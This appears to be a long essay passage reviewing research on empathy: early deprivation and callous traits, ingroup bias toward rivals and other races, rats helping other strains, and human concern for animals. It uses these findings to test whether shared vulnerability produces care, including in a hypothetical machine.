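*High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys* (Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues, 2015) compares callous-unemotional traits, such as lack of guilt and indifference to others' feelings, in 95 children from the trial and 50 who had never lived in an institution. The children were nearly 13 when assessed. Those who had started life in an institution had more of these traits on average. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had fewer than those who had stayed in institutional care.

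The researchers had also filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Boys whose caregivers had responded better to their distress had fewer callous traits years later, and this seemed to explain part of the benefit of foster care. The caregivers' general warmth did not seem to explain it. A foster mother may enjoy playing with a boy and still ignore him when he falls over, and how she responds to his distress seems to matter more for whether he learns to care about other people's.

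This is the best evidence that being looked after affects concern, but it is not decisive. Pasalich and colleagues noted in their review of the trial that the foster and institutional groups did not differ significantly in average scores when boys and girls were combined. The difference appeared when the researchers counted extreme scores, which were about seven times as likely in the institutional group. Few children score at that level, so the figure is imprecise. The caregivers who filled in the questionnaires also knew where each child had lived. The researchers randomly assigned children to foster care or an institution, not to more or less responsive caregivers, so some boys may simply have been easier to comfort.

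Foster care had its largest effect on attachment. Across nearly 20 years of assessments, King and colleagues found a clear reduction of 0.61 standard deviations in reactive attachment disorder, in which children rarely seek or accept comfort. Disinhibited social engagement, in which children are too familiar with strangers, fell by 0.35. Conduct and similar problems fell by only 0.15, which could be chance.

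### Teenagers adopted from Romania

The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children whom British families adopted from Romania in the early 1990s, most of them from severely depriving institutions, along with 52 children adopted within Britain. The children were not placed in institutions at random, but most of those who lived in one had entered in their first weeks of life, so an obvious disability is unlikely to have been the reason, according to *Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation*. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* reports that serious difficulties occurred almost entirely in children who had spent more than six months in an institution.

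*Adolescent callous–unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees* (Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter, 2012) reports ratings of the adoptees' callous traits at about age 15, from a questionnaire scored from 0 to 72. The parents' ratings averaged 26.1 and the teenagers' own averaged 20.4. Only the parents' average was high by the usual thresholds.

Many of the teenagers who seemed callous weren't badly behaved. Kumsta and colleagues classed roughly the top fifth of the sample as high in callous traits. By their parents' ratings, 19 of the 22 fully assessed teenagers in this group did not have conduct disorder, a pattern of serious rule-breaking and aggression. Good adoptive homes may have kept callous traits from leading to bad behaviour, or the high scores may reflect something other than callousness. Among the children with more than six months of deprivation, 26 of 101 had autism-like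 features in childhood, and adoptees with these features tended to score higher for callousness. A teenager who doesn't notice that his sister is upset may look to his parents as if he doesn't care.

The amount of deprivation didn't clearly predict callous traits either. The high group hadn't spent significantly longer in institutions, though the difference came close to significance (*p* = 0.08). Kumsta and colleagues thought genes were unlikely to strongly influence callous traits in this sample, but they had too few participants for a conclusive study of particular genes.

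Children can also become callous in more than one way. Pasalich and colleagues describe a primary type, who react weakly to emotion from the start, largely for genetic reasons, and a secondary type, who react strongly but learn to shut off their feelings after abuse or neglect. Children of the secondary type have felt plenty of distress but have learned to ignore it, perhaps because paying attention to it never brought help.

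Early deprivation doesn't always have this effect. Pasalich and colleagues note that many children in foster or institutional care have normal levels of empathy for their age. The Irish survivors in *Childhood adversity and later life prosocial behavior* said their experiences had made them more alert to other people's suffering, whether they had suffered in institutions or in their own families. Steady early care seems to make concern for others more likely, but people can develop that concern without it, and a few children with devoted parents don't develop it.

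### Whether attachment depends on vulnerability

A defender of the shared-vulnerability claim can reply that without vulnerability there would be no attachment. *Oxytocin and the Neurobiology of Prosocial Behavior* describes how young mammals depend on milk and protection, so that a species whose adults didn't provide them would die out. Within a single childhood, a baby who cries because she is hungry or frightened learns from the person who comes that she can rely on others. A child who never needed anything wouldn't learn this. The Bucharest boys benefited from caregivers who responded to their distress, which was possible only because the boys felt distress.

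This is probably right about human beings, and it means that vulnerability helps people come to care. But the babies who stayed in the institutions were hungry and frightened too. Their needs gave someone the opportunity to look after them, but whether anyone did depended on the staff and the draw. So the reply supports the modest version of the claim, in which vulnerability helps produce concern when someone else responds to it.

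Evolution doesn't guarantee that response either. Newly hatched sea turtles are about as vulnerable as human babies, and few survive to adulthood. Their mother has needs of her own and was once a hatchling herself, but she buries her eggs on the beach and returns to the sea before they hatch.

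## Members of rival groups

At step 6 of the chain, the woman at the bus stop would give her coat just as readily to a man wearing the colours of a team she detests. He gets as cold in a thin shirt as anyone else. All people have much the same bodily needs, so if she cares because of her own needs, his team should make little difference.

In 2005, Mark Levine and colleagues staged a similar scene at an English university. An actor out jogging slipped and clutched his ankle in front of Manchester United supporters. When he wore a Manchester United shirt, 92 per cent of them helped him, compared with 30 per cent when he wore the shirt of their rivals, Liverpool, and 33 per cent when his shirt was plain. The supporters favoured their own side, but they treated the rival no worse than a stranger with no team. The percentages are rough because each group had only about a dozen people, but a gap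 of 60 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Taking half the shocks

Asking a jogger about his ankle takes little effort, but *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences* (2010), by Grit Hein, Tania Singer, Daniel Batson and colleagues, tested whether football fans would accept pain for one another. Each volunteer lay in a brain scanner and saw another man receive painful electric shocks. The man was a fan of either the volunteer's own team or its main rival.

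According to Big Think, the 16 volunteers came from a fan club in Zurich and first sat in a room with a fellow supporter and two rival fans, who were really students working with the experimenters. Later, when one of these men was due to receive a shock, the volunteer could take half of it himself, watch a football video while the other man received all of it, or refuse to help and watch him suffer. The volunteers offered to share the pain more often for a fellow fan, though the difference was not huge. In 144 decisions, they chose to watch the man suffer only nine times.

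A volunteer was most likely to help a fellow fan if his anterior insula had responded strongly to the fan's pain and he reported more empathic concern. Activity in the nucleus accumbens and a low opinion of the rival best predicted that a volunteer would refuse to help him. The nucleus accumbens is part of the ventral striatum, the reward region that was more active in some of Decety's prisoners when they imagined another person's pain. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* also reports that activity in the ventral striatum rose when a rival received the shock.

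If the researchers are right about these regions, a rival's pain can produce a reaction that competes with empathy, such as satisfaction. A fan who feels that satisfaction can still imagine a shock, since he has felt the shocks himself. But the nucleus accumbens responds to many things, so activity there can't establish that anyone was pleased. The sample also had only 16 people. At that size, a correlation has to be about 0.5 or more to reach significance, so a study will usually exaggerate any link it finds.

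The link between self-simulation and helping seems stronger when no rival group is involved. Hein, Lamm and colleagues (2011), in *Skin Conductance Response to the Pain of Others Predicts Later Costly Helping*, recorded tiny changes in sweating while people received painful stimulation and while they saw someone else receive it. People who reacted more strongly to the other person's pain were more likely to take pain in that person's place later, as were those whose reaction to the other's pain more closely matched their reaction to their own. This is some of the best evidence that self-simulation can lead people to accept pain to help someone, at least when that person isn't an opponent.

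### Faces and hands of another race

Unlike football fans, members of a racial group don't choose to belong to it. Xiaojing Xu, Shihui Han and colleagues (2009) showed Chinese and white students clips of a needle or a cotton swab touching someone's face. According to *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex increased when the needle pricked a face of the viewer's own race, but not when it pricked a face of the other race.

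The following year, Alessio Avenanti, Angela Sirigu and Salvatore Aglioti used magnetic pulses to test how people's motor systems respond when they see a needle enter someone's hand. Normally, the signals to the viewer's hand muscles weaken, as they do when the viewer is in pain. This happened when white and Black participants saw a hand of their own race, but not when they saw one of the other race. The difference was larger in people with more implicit racial bias, which psychologists measure by how quickly people associate a race with good or bad words.

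The researchers also showed participants a needle entering a hand that had been coloured violet. The participants had never met anyone with violet skin, but they still responded, so an unfamiliar appearance wasn't enough to prevent the response. They might have seen the violet hand as an ordinary hand in a strange colour, but what they had learned to associate with a particular group probably mattered more than how different the hand looked.

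Meta-analyses support some racial bias in brain responses, but the pattern is more complicated than the early studies suggest. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) combined 50 scanning studies. In empathy tasks, the anterior insula responded more consistently to people of the viewer's own race. Across all social tasks, however, it responded more consistently to members of other groups, perhaps because unfamiliar people attract more attention. Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2025) analysed 19 studies of group bias in empathy and found that the differences clustered in the left anterior insula and the medial prefrontal cortex. Both analyses show where in the brain studies tend to find a difference, but they don't measure its size.

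It is also unclear how much these brain differences affect what people say and do. *Intergroup Empathy* (Čolić, 2023), a review of the research, found bias consistently in studies of neural responses but not consistently in studies of behaviour. Researchers usually attribute this to people not wanting to look racist, but the brain measures may also partly reflect attention or familiarity.

The evidence of racial bias is clearer when people judge how much pain someone is in. *What factors fuel racial bias in pain perception and treatment?* combined 40 experiments with 6,252 people. Participants saw pain less readily on Black faces than on white ones, which made them more likely to recommend unequal treatment. Black participants showed the same tendency, so some of the bias must come from something other than favoring one's own group, such as stereotypes that people of both races have learned.

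### Pleasure at a rival's misfortune

In 2011, Mina Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske scanned the brains of fans of rival baseball teams, the Boston Red Sox and the New York Yankees. According to the summary in *Their pain gives us pleasure* (Cikara, Bruneau and colleagues, 2014), the fans reported pleasure when their rivals failed to score, even against a third team, and their ventral striatum became more active. Fans with a stronger response in this brain region also said they would be more likely to heckle, insult or hit a supporter of the other team.

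A rival's missed chance to score isn't physical pain, and fans have spent years learning to enjoy it. To find out whether competition alone is enough to produce this reaction, Cikara and colleagues assigned people to invented teams with no history, then had them read about good and bad events in the lives of members of both teams. None of the events affected the contest, so participants had nothing to gain from an opponent falling ill or to lose from her winning a prize.

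When the teams were competing, participants felt less empathy for their opponents, took more pleasure in their misfortunes and felt worse about their good luck. When the researchers then added people who belonged to neither team, participants reacted to them much as they did to their own teammates, so the bias came mainly from hostility to the other team rather than from special warmth towards their own.

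Telling participants that their team had pulled ahead or already won did not reduce the bias. If they had been reacting only to a threat, the bias should have faded once the threat was gone. It did shrink when a diagram of social connections made each team look less like a close-knit unit.

Richins, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Empathic Responses Are Reduced to Competitive but Not Non-Competitive Outgroups*, tested whether people respond less to the pain of all outsiders or only to that of rivals. They scanned 69 students at the University of Exeter who had read a made-up news article describing either Cardiff or Sussex as Exeter's long-standing rival. The students then saw pictures of people from all three universities in painful and harmless situations. Their brains responded more to pain than to harmless events when the person came from Exeter or the less competitive university,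 but not when the person came from the rival. The article seems to have influenced which outsiders' pain the students responded to.

Competition doesn't always have this effect. Čolić tested 362 football fans in four experiments. They had little reason to hide their dislike of rivals, but they rated the pain on rival and friendly faces similarly. They also showed no bias when fans described everyday accidents, only when the pain came from a football tackle. This conflicts with Cikara's results, in which competition also affected reactions to unrelated events. One difference is that Cikara's participants knew hardly anything about one another except their teams, whereas a fan describing a broken arm gives the listener something else to think about.

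Bias in what people give is usually smaller than stories of fierce rivalry suggest. In 2014, Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that people cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.32). The difference seemed to come from favouring insiders rather than harming outsiders. This fits Levine's findings on joggers better than Cikara's on teams, probably because most of the cooperation experiments didn't set the groups against each other.

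### The gap between insiders and outsiders

Someone can be very empathetic and still give very little to a rival. *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2017) proposed that people's behaviour towards an opposing group depends less on their overall empathy than on the gap between their empathy for their own group and for the other group. The paper covered how Americans regarded Arabs, how Hungarians regarded refugees and how Greeks regarded Germans.

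The American experiment adapted Cikara's method. Participants joined an English-speaking team that was competing against Arabic speakers, then said how good or bad they felt about events in the lives of both teams' members. Afterwards, they could solve up to 20 extra puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent. A week later, the researchers asked how many visas Arabs should receive and let participants divide money between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes.

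The 84 Americans in the main analysis felt only slightly more empathy for Americans than for Arabs (80.7 compared with 78.3, *d* = 0.23), but those with a larger gap did less for Arabs on each of these measures. In all three countries, people with more empathy for outsiders had more helpful attitudes or behaviour towards them, and people with more empathy for insiders had less helpful ones towards outsiders. Both patterns held after the researchers accounted for people's general empathic concern.

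A simplified version of their model shows why more empathy might not help:

help for outsiders = *a* + *b* × (empathy for outsiders) − *c* × (empathy for insiders)

Suppose *b* and *c* are both 0.5. A programme that raises empathy for everyone by ten points adds five points of help for outsiders and takes away five, so they gain nothing. If it raises empathy only for outsiders, they gain all five points.

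This doesn't mean that loving one's own people makes anyone cruel. The researchers measured people's existing feelings and didn't change them, so hostility to Arabs could have caused both the empathy gap and the lack of help. Among people who felt equal empathy for outsiders, those with more empathy for insiders were also less willing to help outsiders. This is still a problem for the argument that needs lead to empathy and empathy leads to care, because empathy for one side in a conflict may make people less willing to help the other.

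### Cold and thirst across party lines

These studies mostly measured responses to another person's pain or luck. In 2012, Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth tested step 2 of the chain more directly. They studied whether people use a need they currently feel to judge someone else's. Earlier research had found that people often do. In a 2003 study by Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein, people who had just exercised were more likely than people about to exercise to think that lost hikers would suffer from thirst.

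O'Brien and Ellsworth questioned some people at a bus stop in the Michigan winter and others in a warm library. Everyone read about a hiker who was lost in the cold without food, water or extra clothes. The story described the hiker's politics, which either matched or opposed the reader's. When the hiker shared their politics, people at the bus stop judged the hiker to be more bothered by the cold than people in the library did. When the hiker was a political opponent, being cold made no difference to people's judgements.

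In a second study, some participants ate salty snacks without anything to drink. Thirst made them think that other people would be thirstier, but again only people who shared their politics.

Democrats and Republicans have the same need for warmth, and the people at the bus stop were already cold when they read about someone else who was cold. But they didn't apply their own feeling to that person when the person was a political opponent. So even in the case most favourable to self-simulation, having the same need wasn't enough to trigger it.

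However, the result doesn't show that participants cared less about the opponent. People who are cold tend to overestimate how much the cold bothers others, so participants who set their own feelings aside may have judged the hiker more accurately. They also had no chance to help. Both studies come from a single paper, and some other well-known experiments on how bodily sensations affect social judgement have failed to replicate, including one in which holding a hot drink supposedly led people to judge others as having warmer personalities. An independent team would need to repeat O'Brien and Ellsworth's studies before they could support a strong conclusion.

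In the more recent *Empathic Conservatives and Moralizing Liberals*, participants felt less empathy for suffering political opponents than for suffering allies. The bias was stronger among liberals, partly because they judged their opponents' morals more harshly. People may therefore withhold empathy from someone they think is bad, even when they see that the person has needs.

### Help from an outsider

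The boundaries of a group can quickly widen to include rivals. Levine's team repeated the jogging experiment, but first asked the Manchester United supporters about being football fans in general instead of about their club. This time, 70 per cent helped the man in the Liverpool shirt, nearly as many as the 80 per cent who helped a fellow supporter. Only 22 per cent helped the man in the plain shirt, who showed no sign of being a football fan.

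Information about individuals can also reduce the difference in empathy between groups. *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015) found that people felt more empathy for members of their own invented team than for the other team's when they knew nothing else about them. Short descriptions of each person's thoughts and feelings reduced the difference.

In 2016, Hein and other colleagues tested whether people can learn empathy for outsiders by receiving help from them. Swiss men expected painful shocks and knew that another person could give up money to spare them. Some had a Swiss helper, and others had a helper of Balkan descent, from a group that Swiss participants tended to show less empathy towards. Both kinds of helper spared them equally often. The researchers scanned the men's brains before and after the help, while the men watched other people in pain.

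Men who had received help from an outsider later responded more strongly to the pain of a different member of his group. The researchers explained this by prediction error, the difference between what a person expects and what happens. In a simple model of such learning,

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation)

where α is the speed of learning. Suppose a man expects an outsider to help him 20 per cent of the time and a fellow countryman 80 per cent of the time, and α is 0.3. If the outsider helps, the error is 0.8 and the man's expectation rises from 0.20 to 0.44. If the countryman helps, the error is only 0.2 and the expectation rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The same kindness teaches him more when it comes from someone he didn't trust. Men whose insula showed a larger error signal later had a larger increase in empathy, and about two helpful acts were enough for a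 noticeable change.

As with the children in Bucharest, being vulnerable let the men learn from someone's kindness but wasn't enough on its own. They could always feel pain, but they responded more to the outsider's group only after one of its members had spared them some. The study measured brain responses rather than help, so it's unclear whether the men would have helped the next outsider they met.

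People can learn the same thing without needing help themselves. In *The social transmission of empathy relies on observational reinforcement learning*, participants watched others react to someone's pain with much or little empathy, and their own empathy changed accordingly. A child raised among people who are indifferent to outsiders' pain may learn to be indifferent to it as well.

### Rats raised with another strain

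Researchers can choose which group a rat grows up in, which they can't do with a human baby. In a method that Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason introduced in 2011, one rat is trapped in a clear plastic tube while another moves freely around it. The free rat can open the tube's door from outside, and many rats learn to do so over several days.

In 2014, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used this method with a white strain of rat and a strain with black patches. White rats freed strangers of their own strain but generally not patched strangers. After sharing a cage with one patched rat for two weeks, they also freed patched rats they had never met.

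The researchers then moved some white rats at birth to patched families, where they grew up without seeing another white rat. As adults, these rats freed patched strangers but not white ones. They had the same kind of body, needs and genes as the white rats they left in the tube, so biological likeness doesn't explain why they helped.

Some researchers doubt that the rats cared about the rat in the tube. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that rats open the door because they want company. If so, the experiments would be weaker evidence about empathy, but familiarity would still matter, since the rats would prefer the company of the kind of rat they grew up with.

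The rats' brain activity also suggests that distress isn't what separates those that help from those that don't. In 2021, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues reported that many of the same regions, including the insula, became active whether the trapped rat was of a familiar or an unfamiliar strain. The nucleus accumbens was more active only for the familiar strain, which the rats helped. In Hein's study of football fans, activity there predicted refusing to help a rival. Both results make sense if the region signals reward, because a rat can find it rewarding to free a companion and a fan can find it rewarding to see a rival suffer.

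A 2022 study by Jocelyn Breton and colleagues also found that adolescent rats freed rats of both strains, while adults favoured their own. The rats had needs throughout their lives, so the bias must have developed for some other reason.

### Likeness, familiarity and competition

People may feel less empathy for outsiders because outsiders seem unlike them, are strangers or are competitors. These three usually occur together in everyday life, but some experiments separate them.

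Likeness has the closest connection to self-simulation. In *Embodying an outgroup*, participants felt a touch on their own face while seeing the same touch on the face of someone from another racial group, which makes the two faces seem more alike. Afterwards, seeing that group's faces touched helped them detect faint touches on their own faces more than it had before. O'Brien and Ellsworth's results also depended on likeness, but in politics rather than bodily needs. The violet hands and the fostered rats show that physical likeness isn't always necessary, and the rats also show that it isn't sufficient.

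Familiarity best explains the rats' behavior, and there is some similar evidence in people. In 2015, Yuan Cao and colleagues found that Chinese students in Australia responded more to white people's pain if they had more everyday contact with white people. PsyPost's *Brain imaging study suggests that interactions with other cultures can reverse racial bias in empathy* describes white participants who, after interacting with people in a new social environment, had brain responses to pain on Asian faces but not on white ones. Their attitudes to Asians were no better than those of a comparison group, so the change apparently didn't require them to like Asians more. But familiarity can't explain the response to the violet hands, and it doesn't make Red Sox fans in Boston empathize with Yankees fans, whom they know well.

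Competition best explains why people enjoy an opponent's pain instead of ignoring it. It is consistent with what happened among farmers short of grass and among neighbours who had fought on opposite sides in a war, but it can't account for every bias. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, researchers assigned people to mixed-race teams. The participants felt more similar to their own team, but their brains' responses to pain still differed by race and not by team. *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2018) reported that teams did alter the racial difference, so invented groups affect these responses only in some cases.

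Vulnerability alone wouldn't make a machine see people as like itself, become familiar with them, or avoid competing with them. If empathy depends mostly on likeness, the machine would have to see people as like itself in the ways it considers important, and a shared need for energy or repair might not count. If empathy depends mostly on familiarity, the machine would have to live among people, perhaps from the beginning, and among enough different people not to favour only the ones it knows. If empathy depends mostly on a lack of competition, the machine and the people around it couldn't want the same scarce things, and a machine with needs of its own has more to compete for than one without.

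## Animals of other species

A stray dog in the bus shelter would be cold for much the same reason as the man in the thin shirt. Dogs need warmth and food, and they feel pain and fear. Animals are therefore the closest humans have come to meeting vulnerable beings of another kind. If people care about others because they have needs themselves, they should also care about dogs, pigs and perhaps fish, even when doing so is somewhat inconvenient.

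### How concern falls with evolutionary distance

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, tested how people's concern varies across species, using photographs of 52 species that included humans, four plants and a fungus. Each volunteer saw 22 random pairs online. Some volunteers chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, which the researchers call empathy. Others chose which organism they would save first if both were in danger of death, which the researchers call compassion. The empathy task measures how confident people are in their cognitive empathy, since nobody checked whether they understood the organism or shared its feelings.

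A species' score was the share of its pairs in which people chose it. The researchers used the choices of 2,347 European adults to compare these scores with the time since each species last shared an ancestor with humans, which is 6.7 million years for chimpanzees and about 1.5 billion for plants. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12. They fell as that time increased and levelled off at about 611 million years (95 per cent confidence interval 518 to 703). Compassion scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.08, fell more slowly and levelled off at about 565 million years (413 to 797). Species that scored high on one measure usually scored high on the other (*r* = 0.87).

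The researchers found no sudden drop in empathy at the boundaries people often use in ethics, such as those between humans and animals or between animals and plants. They think people respond to visible features they share with an organism, such as a head and a front and back. Bivalves such as scallops are animals but have no obvious head, and they scored about as low for empathy as plants did. Looks don't always match ancestry. A coelacanth is more closely related to humans than to a trout, but it looks much more like the trout.

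A few species did not fit the pattern. People were far less willing to save a tick than its empathy score predicted, perhaps because ticks are parasites. But the great white shark, which is also dangerous, had a fairly high compassion score. So did the oak, although hardly anyone can empathise with a tree. Miralles and colleagues note that sharks and oaks are both large, and that earlier research found a preference for large animals.

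The scores only rank species against one another. A score of 0.12 means that volunteers chose the other species in most pairs, but they may still have felt something for the one they passed over. The volunteers also gave up nothing to save anyone. Still, scallops and chimpanzees can both starve or be crushed, so having needs doesn't explain the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking.

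A defender of the shared-vulnerability claim can reply that people doubt whether a scallop suffers at all. If so, people may care about every creature they believe can fare badly, but believe this of fewer creatures than the claim's critics do. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) makes the related point that people often feel more compassion for octopuses or fish after learning how intelligent these animals can be, or how attentive to their young.

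### Beliefs about minds, and species itself

People might put humans first because they think humans have richer minds, or simply because they are human. Philosophers and psychologists call the second kind of preference speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer considers it a prejudice like racism, but according to *The Speciesism Debate*, Bernard Williams argued that being human is itself morally relevant. Psychologists can measure the preference without deciding whether it is justified.

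In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the two explanations in six studies with 2,217 people. In the first study, Americans chose whether to save a human or a chimpanzee, and the researchers varied how advanced each one's mind was. But a human with a severe mental impairment still belongs to a species whose members usually have advanced minds, so a later study used invented extraterrestrial species with either advanced or basic minds.

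Most participants saved the human even when the other being's mental abilities equalled or exceeded the human's. When everything else was equal, people favoured the more mentally capable individual, but they considered mental ability more important in animals than in humans. Many also thought that members of other species should put their own kind first, while some treated humans as more valuable no matter who was choosing.

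Other studies support the same conclusion. In *The moral standing of animals*, Caviola (2019), with Jim Everett and Nadira Faber, found that people valued some species less even after the researchers accounted for beliefs about intelligence and sentience. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* describes a more extreme result, in which people thought humans deserved greater protection than animals even when the humans had no capacity for suffering. The researchers in that study couldn't completely rule out that people valued some other difference between humans and animals, but they considered this unlikely.

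If people care less about animals because they think simpler minds suffer less, that is compatible with the shared-vulnerability claim. Caring less because of species is a bigger problem for the claim, because the person choosing knows that the animal can suffer and still ranks it below someone who can't. However, these dilemmas only measure whom people put first. A father who saves his own child first may still care a great deal about the other child.

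### Children on sinking boats

Young children seem to have a much weaker preference for humans over other animals than adults do. Wilks et al. (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, told 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults about two sinking boats and asked which they would save.

| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| One person or one dog: saved the person | 35% | 85% |
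| One person or one dog: saved the dog | 28% | 8% |
| One person or one pig: saved the person | 57% | 93% |
| One person or one pig: saved the pig | 18% | 3% |

Asked to choose between saving one person and 100 dogs, 71 per cent of the children saved the dogs and 61 per cent of the adults saved the person. The paper's abstract says that "almost all adults" saved one human over even 100 dogs or pigs, which overstates the result for dogs.

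To combine each participant's answers, the researchers gave each choice log₂(2*x*) points, where *x* is the number of beings in the larger group. Saving one person instead of ten dogs counted for 4.3 points (log₂ 20), and saving one person instead of 100 dogs for 7.6 (log₂ 200). The highest possible score was about 15, and zero meant no overall preference. Children averaged 0.24 when the animals were dogs and 4.58 when they were pigs. Adults averaged 9.89 for dogs and 12.3 for pigs. Children who regularly spent time with dogs leaned slightly towards the dogs (−2.26).

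Children and adults had similar views of how intelligent humans, dogs and pigs are and how much they can feel, so something else probably explains why adults favoured humans more. *Becoming Speciesist* (Caviola, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the United States and Spain with a story in which magical snow made some people and monkeys very clever and others less so, though all could feel pain and emotion equally. Choices were scored −1 for saving the person, 0 for being undecided and 1 for saving the monkey. When both were very clever, American adults averaged −0.62 and American children −0.14, while Spanish adults averaged −0.60 and Spanish children −0.18. But when the choice was between one person and five monkeys, which only the Spanish participants faced, children and adults did not differ significantly.

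Wilks et al. suggest that people learn their strong preference for humans, perhaps in adolescence, when they find out how adults use animals. That is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone over time, and the preference did not clearly increase between the ages of five and nine. The children may also have thought of the animals they saved as much like people, since a child who knows pigs mainly from *Peppa Pig* thinks of them as creatures that talk and live in houses.

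### Comparing animals with people, or people with animals

*When Closing the Human–Animal Divide Expands Moral Concern* (Bastian, Costello and colleagues, 2012) found that pointing out what humans and animals have in common can make people care more about animals, but that the effect depends on whether animals are compared to humans or humans to animals.

In the first of three studies, 36 Australian students wrote about how humans and animals are similar, then marked which of 26 animals they felt obliged to show concern for. Those who described animals as like humans marked about 20 on average, and those who described humans as like animals marked about 14. The students chose which comparison to make, so those who were already more concerned about animals might have preferred to describe animals as like humans. In the second study, the researchers therefore gave students an article that made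 one comparison or the other. Again, the students who read that animals are like humans marked more animals (15 compared with 10).

The third study, of 109 Canadian students, added a control group who wrote about telephones and computers. Students who wrote about what makes animals similar to humans marked an average of 14.6 animals, compared with 10.9 in the control group, so this comparison widened concern. Writing about what makes humans similar to animals made no difference, with an average of 10.7.

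Bastian and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Amos Tversky's model of similarity, in which people give more weight to the distinctive features of whatever they are comparing than to those of what they compare it with. A simple version is

similarity of *A* to *B* = shared features − α × (features only *A* has) − β × (features only *B* has)

where α is larger than β. Suppose people think humans and cows share ten features, humans have eight of their own and cows have two, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The similarity of cows to humans is 10 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.8, but the similarity of humans to cows is only 10 − 6.4 − 0.4 = 3.2. People know more about humans, so a human seems less like a cow than a cow seems like a human.

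The samples were small, and marking an animal on a list requires no sacrifice. In the second study, the researchers excluded two students who had read that humans are like animals, because each had marked more than 23 animals. A rough calculation suggests that study's result would not have been statistically significant with those two included.

If the result is right, it matters for the shared-vulnerability claim. The article comparing humans to animals reminded readers of their own needs by describing how hunger and the wish to avoid pain influence much of what people do. But someone who accepts that she is a hungry, fragile animal has no particular reason to think better of cows. To do that, she apparently has to see the cow as something like a person.

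### Liking animals and eating them

Figures from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization suggest that people kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat, or about ten for every human alive. Most of them are chickens. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimated in 2024 that fishing also kills between 1.1 and 2.2 trillion wild fish in an average year.

Many people who eat these animals like animals and would hate to hurt one. Psychologists call this the meat paradox, and some of them think people resolve it by changing what they believe about the animals. The three studies in *Don't mind meat?*, by Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues, found that people attributed weaker minds to animals they considered suitable to eat, and that meat eaters were motivated to deny these animals' minds when reminded that meat involves suffering.

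Eating even a snack of meat may reduce people's concern for animals. In *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010) gave people either dried beef or dried nuts. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and rated a cow's moral status lower. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) had people read about an animal in a distant country. People thought the animal was less able to suffer when it was described as food, whether or not anyone killed it.

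These findings weaken the reply that people care about every creature they believe can suffer. If people believe a cow suffers less because they want to eat it, that belief is partly a result of their lack of concern. Lowering their estimate of its suffering is another way to end their own discomfort without helping the cow.

People treat their pets very differently. Americans spent about $150 billion on pets in 2024, according to the American Pet Products Association. Some owners also take serious risks for their pets. After Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005, a survey for the Fritz Institute found that 44 per cent of those who had stayed did so at least partly because they didn't want to leave their pets.

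This devotion doesn't seem to come from a considered view that pets matter more. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) compared people's choices when they thought emotionally with their choices when they deliberated. Thinking emotionally made people less inclined to put humans before animals, but more inclined to put dogs before other animals. Caviola and Capraro infer from this that on reflection people give dogs and pigs roughly equal moral status, though most of these people presumably still eat pork.

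### How much this concern counts for

Sutskever's remark to Patel that humans feel empathy for animals is easy to defend. People care about whales even though nobody set out to make them care and whales can't help them in return. Miralles and colleagues suggest that animals with humanlike features trigger responses that evolved for dealing with other people, much as a cuckoo chick exploits another bird's parental care. Children show much of this concern before anyone has persuaded them to. Some adults act on it every day by not eating food they used to enjoy.

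*Diet Predicts Mind and Moral Concern* (2024) compared how people regard "beloved" animals, such as butterflies, and "loathed" ones, such as wasps. Vegetarians and vegans showed more moral concern than omnivores for all the animals, and made less of a distinction between the two kinds. In Wilks et al.'s studies, older adults put humans before dogs more strongly than younger adults did, which could reflect a wider change in attitudes between generations.

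The less hopeful reading is based on what people do when an animal's interests conflict with their own. Most people in rich countries could eat well without meat, so their competing interest is often taste, habit or price rather than survival. Sparing the animal would take a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the coat at step 5, but the animal usually loses. Understanding an animal doesn't necessarily protect it either. Miralles and colleagues think that being able to read a wild mammal's reactions may have helped early humans hunt it.

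People's good treatment of pets is also weaker evidence than it seems of how they respond to vulnerable creatures that nobody has bred to please them. People have bred dogs for thousands of years and have probably favoured those they found appealing, so a modern dog owes some of its charm to that selection. For this reason, the photographs in the species study included no domestic animals.

The animal evidence shows that beings with needs can come to care about others very unlike themselves, without anyone planning it. It gives much less reason to expect that they will treat those others well. The number of animals people kill is better evidence of how they treat animals than the number they would save from an imaginary boat, because it reflects what people do when something they want is at stake.

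### Likeness, looks, dependence and use

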